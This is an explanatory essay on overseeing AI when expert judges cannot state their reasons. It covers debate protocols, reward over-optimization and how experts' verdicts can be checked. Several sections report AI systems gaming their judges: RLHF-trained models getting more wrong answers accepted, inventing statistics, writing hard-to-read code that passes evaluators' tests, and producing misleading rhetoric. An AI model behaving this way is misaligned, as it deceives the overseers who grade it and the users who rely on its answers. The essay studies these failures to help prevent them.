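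Christiano played a similar game with images that the judge couldn't see. One debater might say that the picture shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then add that two lines meeting at 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. If the debaters disagree about a single pixel, the judge may look at it. After three rounds, Christiano thought the honest debater could win quite easily. He took this as a sign that amplification could classify images too, by working up from the pixels through the same chain of claims.

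Dai replied that this works only if the judge explicitly understands how the categories differ. People can reliably tell apart photographs of two people who look alike, often without knowing how the faces differ. A capable debater might find the difference by measuring both faces in older photographs, much as outsiders worked out how to describe what chick sexers saw. But a debater has no comparable reference for an editor's sense of good prose.

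### A judge that gave no reasons

The judge in Irving and colleagues' experiment couldn't explain anything. It was a neural network trained to recognise handwritten digits from a few random pixels. An honest debater and a liar each named a digit and then took turns revealing pixels.

| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy with random pixels | Honest debater's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% |
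| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% |

The judge did much better when debaters chose its evidence than when it saw random pixels, even though the liar counted as winning if any of the nine wrong digits would have fooled it. This suggests that debate can improve verdicts without asking the judge for reasons. Random pixels are a weak comparison, so *Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments*, a follow-up, also compares debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser chooses the evidence. The liar could pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 especially easily, so it was benefiting from the judge's consistent weaknesses.

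Theoretical work on debate usually treats the human judge as an oracle, meaning that the method uses her answers without examining how she reached them. She answers the questions at the ends of the argument, which can't be broken down further. In theory, the method works with only her verdict, and it can accomplish a lot this way if she can judge the question as a whole.

Suppose an editor can reliably pick the better of two opening paragraphs. Alice chooses one from 1,000 candidates, Bob offers another from the same set, and the editor picks between them. Alice can be sure of winning only if hers is the best of the 1,000, because otherwise Bob can offer a better one. The editor makes one comparison instead of the 999 needed for a knockout tournament, but training Alice and Bob would take many such debates.

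This stops working if the editor can miss something that only an argument would reveal. Irving and colleagues give the example of a holiday in Bali, which looks better than Alaska until someone mentions that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. The debate then has to continue, and the judge has to follow the reasons. The rules also let a debater win by exposing one flaw in the other's case, even if the judge still finds the rest convincing. An expert with good tacit judgment would have to set aside her overall impression, which may be the most accurate judgment she can give. Irving and colleagues warn that their theory may not hold if people can't formalize their criteria.

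### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

An honest AI debater may know that its opponent is wrong without being able to show where, like the chess master who is certain that a move is bad but can't fault the argument for it. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), describes 2020 studies by Beth Barnes in which people acted as the debaters. Dishonest debaters could win by using ambiguous language or obfuscated arguments, whose flaws are very hard to find.

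Suppose a liar gives a 100-step argument with one false step that looks just like the others. The honest debater knows that the conclusion is wrong but has to guess which step to attack. If it picks one at random, the judge will find that step sound 99 times out of 100, and the liar will win. Debate assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling it, but in this case refuting it is harder.

The original theory allowed the honest debater an unrealistic amount of computation, a related weakness that Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras worked on in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*. When Brown-Cohen and colleagues presented this work in 2024, they still listed obfuscated arguments and systematic errors by judges as open problems.

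*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) gives the debaters different jobs. The prover splits a claim into smaller ones, and the estimator gives each a probability of being true. The prover then picks a probability that it says is too high or too low, and the debate continues from there. The estimator never has to find the false step, so it can rate the conclusion as probably false without saying why. For example, if it gives each of the 100 steps a 99% chance of being true, and the steps are independent, the chance that all of them are true is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

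The weakness is that if each step had a 99.9% chance instead, the conclusion would have a 90% chance, and hardly anyone can tell 99% from 99.9%. The method's guarantees assume stability, which roughly means the answer doesn't depend on such tiny differences. *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a summary by Brown-Cohen and Irving, says the method needs stability to be useful but not to be safe, because it discourages dishonesty either way.

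Barnes was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should change people's minds much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for methods that break questions down. UK AISI's agenda says nobody had tested the method empirically and suggests trying it with human participants. It would be especially interesting to use experts as the estimators, because giving a probability lets them express a hunch they can't explain.

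### When the judge is wrong about some questions

If a debate treats human verdicts as settled, a consistent mistake in them can decide the outcome. In 2025, Geoffrey Irving proposed a way to tolerate some mistakes without knowing where they are. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε (epsilon) of questions.

Alice argues that a claim is true, and Bob argues against it. Bob also chooses a rule that selects at most a fraction ε of all questions, and he may replace the judge's answers to those questions with anything he likes. If Alice can still win, her argument would survive any set of mistakes of that size.

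For example, suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overturn 10 answers. If Alice's case that a treatment is safe depends on one doctor's verdict about one patient, Bob overturns it and wins. If it depends on a majority of verdicts about 25 different patients, he would have to overturn 13, which he can't do.

Bob's rule would usually be too long to write out, so Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob at the start of the debate and asking it whether the rule covers each question that comes up. Checking the copy on random questions shows whether it applies the rule too broadly.

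It matters a great deal which questions ε is measured on. A doctor might be wrong about 1% of ordinary cases, with all her errors involving newborns. Trained debaters could learn to steer every argument towards newborns, and she would then be wrong about nearly every question that reached her. Irving notes that developers can see which questions trained debaters raise, but they would still have to assume an error rate for those questions.

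Dai asked how anyone could set ε when many of the questions have no known answers to check against. Irving replied that developers can sometimes get better answers by spending more, for example on larger teams of experts with more time, and compare those with the ordinary verdicts. Otherwise, they can raise ε until the system stops making progress on its task and then lower it a little.

The first answer doesn't help if the whole team learned the same outdated dose. The second shows how much error tolerance is practical for a developer, which may be too little to cover the experts' mistakes. Questions with known outcomes are a better guide where they exist. A doctor who makes no mistakes on 300 of them probably has an error rate below about 1% on questions of that kind. For an editor's judgments of style, there may be no good way to set ε.

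### Putting the expert in the judge's seat

Debate research usually assumes that the judge knows less than the debaters. A presentation slide published by the Future of Life Institute (2019) is headed "Expert debaters lay judge". UK AISI's agenda similarly assumes that the model knows more about the task than its raters do. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used weaker language models in place of human judges. These set-ups suit the aim of supervising very capable AI, but they reveal little about a judge who knows more than she can explain.

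Testing that would take cases with known outcomes and experts who give a verdict before and after the debate. Suppose a doctor is right about 160 of 200 cases at first. After the debates, she corrects 18 of her mistakes but gives up 12 correct verdicts because she can't answer an argument against them, so she finishes with 166. Debate has helped overall, but the developer should look at those 12 cases separately, and compare her final score with how she does when she just gets more time.

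Until there is good evidence of this kind, it makes sense to give such experts only the steps that suit them:

| Step | What it needs | Suitable for an expert who can't explain? |
|---|---|---|
| Splitting a question | Stated reasons, since she has to know what the answer depends on | Only partly |
| Answering the smallest questions | A verdict on a fragment | Only if her skill works on fragments |
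| Combining the answers | A verdict on the whole | Yes, if she can also see the case |
| Attacking an argument | A checkable reason | No, so leave it to an AI |
| Deciding a disputed step | Usually the ability to check a reason | Only if she can see or hear the answer directly |
| Choosing between two finished outputs | A verdict | Yes, if she can take in both |

A doctor could therefore read a whole medical answer, with AI assistants looking up doses and pointing out possible faults, and then give one overall verdict. Judging the whole answer at once loses some of the protection against manipulation that splitting it into small pieces was meant to provide. It also can't extend her judgment to cases she couldn't assess even with help.

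### Dividing cases instead of judgments

Developers can also leave each judgment whole and divide the cases between people and AI raters. This works if the two are good at different cases and something indicates which is which, such as the AI's confidence. Suppose they judge 1,000 answers:

| | AI confident (700 answers) | AI unsure (300 answers) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI judges everything | 95% | 60% | 845 |
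| Expert judges everything | 85% | 80% | 835 |
| AI takes the first group, expert the second | 95% | 80% | 905 |

The combination beats either judge alone and needs only 300 verdicts from the expert, without reasons. But this advantage depends on the AI being right when it is confident. If the AI's accuracy on the first group were 80%, having the expert judge everything would work better than the combination.

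The AI could also help the expert with every case. UK AISI's agenda includes the question of whether people given such help tend to ignore it or follow it uncritically. An expert who can't explain her verdict may be especially likely to give way when an assistant offers fluent reasons for a different one. As with discussions between experts, recording her verdict beforehand would show how often that happens.

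Developers also have a reason besides accuracy to send a case to a person. If the question is what people value, their considered approval is part of what makes an answer right. Even if an AI became very good at predicting that approval, developers would still need new human verdicts to check its predictions, especially for situations nobody had faced before.

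## What happens when an AI is trained hard against such a judge?

Training an AI on an expert's verdicts gives her new kinds of output to judge. A doctor may be right about 90% of ordinary medical answers, but nobody wrote those answers to win her approval. RLHF pushes a model towards whatever scores well. If the doctor responds to a cue that usually accompanies good answers, the model can learn to include that cue in bad answers.

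Any judge can have this weakness. It is harder to guard against when the expert's knowledge is tacit, because neither she nor the developer knows which cues her verdicts depend on.

### One quality and one cue

Suppose an editor wants sound arguments but unknowingly judges drafts by how polished they are. With human writers this does little harm, because people who argue well usually write well too. If both qualities follow bell curves and their correlation is 0.8, she picks the sounder of two drafts about 80% of the time by picking the more polished one.

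Now suppose she chooses her favourite of 100 drafts. On average, it will be about 2.5 standard deviations more polished than a typical draft. Its expected soundness is 2.5 times the correlation, which depends on who wrote the drafts:

| Source of the drafts | Correlation | She picks the sounder of two | Polish of her favourite | Soundness of her favourite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human writers | 0.8 | 80% | +2.5 | +2.0 |
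| An AI that can polish any argument | 0 | 50% | +2.5 | 0 |
| An AI that adds polish at the argument's expense | −0.4 | 37% | +2.5 | −1.0 |

The judge would be equally impressed by all three favourites. Training tends to move a model down the table, because polish earns the reward and is easier to produce than a sound argument. A developer who tested her only on human drafts would think she was still right 80% of the time.

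Real experts use many cues, and some are hard to fake, so the damage will usually be smaller, though the developer can't tell in advance by how much.

### How hard to push

A reward model adds its own errors, since it only approximates the expert. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so they could look up the "true" score of any output. They trained smaller reward models on its choices, then optimized a language model against those smaller models. In what is called over-optimization, the true score rose at first and then fell, even as the smaller models' scores kept rising.

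One way to optimize is to generate n answers and keep the one the reward model scores highest. For this method, the true score followed a simple formula:

true score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the selected answers have moved from what the model would normally write, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β is how quickly the reward model's mistakes reduce that improvement. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at d = α/β, so going twice as far as the best stopping point eliminates the whole gain.

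Gao and colleagues think this fall comes mainly from outputs unlike any the reward model learned from. For example, longer answers may be better throughout its training data, but answers ten times as long as those may not be. Random noise in the scores wouldn't cause the fall. If true quality has a variance of 1 and bell-shaped noise has a variance of 0.5, then two thirds of any extra score (1 ÷ 1.5) is real quality, however hard the developer selects.

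More verdicts help, but slowly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) argues that the achievable gain grows roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If this holds exactly, doubling the gain from 1,000 comparisons would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. The paper's experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, fitted this curve well. A plain logarithm, under which doubling the gain would take a million comparisons, fitted almost as well. Either way, a developer with a few hundred expert verdicts should optimize gently, perhaps by generating a handful of answers and keeping the best.

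Both studies used a simulated judge whose scores were correct by definition, so they show what happens when a reward model departs from the expert but not what happens when the expert is wrong.

### Learning to persuade the evaluator

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested real people. They trained models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then asked evaluators whether the outputs were correct. Evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. After RLHF, they approved more outputs, although the models were hardly more accurate. They also accepted more of the wrong ones:

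| Task | Wrong outputs accepted before RLHF | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The programming results are especially relevant to experts who rely on quick impressions. Evaluators often started by looking for code that would fail in unusual cases, and the trained model made fewer of these mistakes. Its faulty programs were also harder to read and could pass every test the evaluators wrote. The model had never seen those tests, but training had rewarded it for passing two simple tests much like the ones people tend to write.

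The evidence for the reading results is weaker. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the software had cut the passages so short that 86% to 88% of questions could not be answered from what remained. The reward model was not given the passages at all. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full text and switched to a newer language model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%, with no sign that the model was gaming the reward. They re-ran only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human study.

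Wen's team defended the design in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique. They said that such software commonly cuts inputs, and that they hid the passage from the reward model because people with little time can't check a long text either. That is a fair reason to limit what the judge sees, but a poor one to limit what the answering model sees, because a model that can't find the right answer can only learn to sound right. This objection applies less to the programming result, because the software cut only about a third of those problems short, and the critics themselves doubted that this explained most of the effect.

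*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF can raise satisfaction while lowering honesty. After training, evaluators gave the top rating to over 80% of a model's responses, 48% more than before. On one set of tests, the model produced more empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Which mistakes are left

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that training on human approval concentrates a model's remaining errors where reviewers are least likely to catch them. The paper is about AI systems that do safety research, but the argument applies to any judge with blind spots.

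Suppose a doctor catches 90% of a model's obvious errors and 10% of its subtle ones, and training removes exactly the errors she catches:

| | Obvious errors | Subtle errors | Errors she catches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50 | 50 | 50 of 100 |
| After training | 5 | 45 | 9 of 50 |

The model now makes half as many errors as before, but the errors she reports have fallen by 82%, so it looks much better than it is. Her catch rate has dropped from 50% to 18%, although her skill hasn't changed. If training also teaches the model to replace obvious errors with subtle ones, the real improvement could be even smaller, or disappear.

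Bowkis and colleagues present an argument, not an experiment, and they don't think it applies equally to every task. They count writing among the tasks that people can supervise reliably even without clear criteria. People may reliably spot clumsy sentences, but they seem less likely to catch a subtle flaw in the argument of a long essay.

### From human-made cases to AI-made ones

An expert's intuition depends on cues that reliably predicted the outcome while she was learning, as Kahneman and Klein's conditions require. Most of today's experts learned from human work. A precise figure from a person often means he looked something up, but an AI can invent one with no extra effort. In one of Wen and colleagues' examples, the trained model made up economic statistics to support a wrong answer, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

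AI systems may also make what Bowkis and colleagues call alien mistakes, which don't resemble human ones. For example, an AI doing research might test whether another model is scheming and put the word "scheming" in the test file's name, where the other model can read it. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check. Similarly, an experienced editor knows the mistakes that tired or careless writers make, but this may not help her notice when an AI writes flawless prose about a book that doesn't exist.

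Unfamiliar work can also be better than it looks. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo surprised both the champion Lee Sedol, its opponent, and the commentators with a move now known as move 37. A judge who marked down every move that looked wrong to her could have trained the program not to play moves like that.

A developer therefore can't assume that an expert who judged human work well, or even last year's AI outputs, will judge current AI outputs well. Replacing her with an AI judge may not solve the problem, since some AI judges prefer AI writing to good human work.

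### When someone can check the work

In physics calculations, by contrast, experts write down their working. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) uses 50 unpublished research problems, supplied by experts, with answers that are hard to guess. GPT-6 Astra solved 49 of them. The researchers had at first marked several of those 49 answers wrong, but when they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. In each case, the corrected solution matched the model's.

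If an editor and an AI disagree about a paragraph, she has no calculation to check. She may have made a mistake, or she may have noticed something the AI missed. Debates or AI critics might uncover a reason, but only if someone can state what the disagreement depends on.

Even in physics, some expert judgment is tacit. Chandra and colleagues write that physicists largely share a sense of which problems are interesting, and that AI agents asked for new problems tend to dwell on uninteresting details. They add that this is only their impression, which they can't quantify. Training a model to propose problems that physicists like would therefore be riskier than training it to solve them, because the physicists' approval would be almost the only check.

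### Fresh verdicts and known outcomes

The simplest precaution is to train in rounds. After each round, experts judge the model's current outputs and the developer retrains the reward model. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues estimated that splitting the same amount of optimization into k rounds would raise the true score by β × d × ln(k), so going from one round to two would help as much as going from two to four.

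In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with small models and a simulated judge. Over-optimization shrank from round to round but remained after the fourth, and most methods gained little after the third. Retraining on the verdicts from all rounds worked much better than using only the latest. Each round used preferences on 1,000 requests. A human expert who spent three minutes on each request would need 50 hours per round.

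New verdicts from the expert correct a reward model that has drifted away from her judgment, but they don't correct errors in the judgment itself. If she likes answers with invented statistics, her new verdicts will favor them too. Correcting such errors requires known outcomes. When Wen and colleagues rewarded a model for correctness instead of predicted human approval, its accuracy improved and its wrong answers misled people far less often.

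Where outcomes are too expensive to use as the reward, a developer can still use them to check whether the model is learning to fool the judge. After each round of training, the doctor could judge 100 of the model's current answers that the developer knows to be wrong, mixed with sound ones. If she accepted 20 of the wrong answers before training and 35 afterwards, the model has probably become better at getting errors past her, and the developer should stop training or change the reward. An editor's work rarely has such outcomes, so there the developer has to rely mainly on planted faults and gentle optimization.

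### Crediting what the expert thought she saw

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes a way to learn from mistaken approval. It starts from an experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the evaluators approved because it looked like a grasp. Ordinary training then rewards the wrong behaviour, but a developer who knew what the evaluators believed could treat their approval as approval of grasping.

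In their model, an expert's score is the sum of the features she believes are present, each multiplied by how much she values it. Say a doctor values a checked dose at 3 points and a kind tone at 1. She gives an answer 4 points because she believes it has both, but nobody checked the dose, so by her own standard it deserves 1. Ordinary training would encourage more answers like it, while training with a correct model of her beliefs would encourage answers that have both a checked dose and a kind tone.

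This only works if her beliefs vary enough. If she always assumes that the doses in kind answers have been checked, we can learn from her scores that kindness and a checked dose are worth 4 points together, but not how many points each is worth. She would also need to score something like a brusque answer whose dose she believes has been checked.

When an expert's knowledge is tacit, the larger problem is that nobody has a list of the features she uses. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of a large AI model might be rich enough to include them. They have not tested this theoretical proposal in an experiment, and the developer would still have to find out what the expert believed about each output. Asking "What did you notice?" on a feedback form could provide some evidence of those beliefs.

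### Teaching experts with new examples

If experts' cues are out of date, some experts may be able to learn new ones. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tried this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a program that became better at chess than any human by playing against itself. They searched its internal activity for patterns behind its plans, and kept those that contained something missing from human games and helped another AI choose moves. They then found chess positions that illustrated each pattern.

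Four top grandmasters tried to solve such positions, studied AlphaZero's moves, then tried again, and all four improved. In one position, most players would make a capture on the side of the board near the king, but AlphaZero moved its queen to prepare to regroup on the other side. The grandmasters learned from examples like this without a stated rule, which is encouraging for experts whose knowledge is tacit.

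The study is small, and its before-and-after comparison can't rule out that the players improved partly by getting used to this kind of puzzle. AlphaZero was also an unusually trustworthy teacher, because its results show that its moves are good. Examples from an AI trained to please editors could teach an editor to like the AI's bad habits. To teach doctors to spot AI-made errors, a developer would need recent AI answers with known outcomes, and would then have to test the doctors on new ones.

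### Whether experts keep their skill

Experts who work with AI may also lose some of the skill that made their verdicts useful. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 patients after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

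This result is worrying, but the study didn't randomly assign doctors to work with or without AI, so something else may have caused the drop. Including examinations done with AI, the centres did 1,382 in the later period, up from 795 in the earlier one, and busier doctors may have looked less carefully. The study also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or had come to expect a prompt, or whether the drop lasted. Spotting growths on live video is also a different task from judging an AI's written answers.

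The possibility that AI assistance weakens experts' own judgment is still serious enough to check for. Developers can test experts without assistance on cases with known outcomes, and compare the results with those from before the assistance began. They should keep the difficulty of the cases similar over time, because otherwise the experts could seem to be getting worse when the AI outputs have just become harder to judge.
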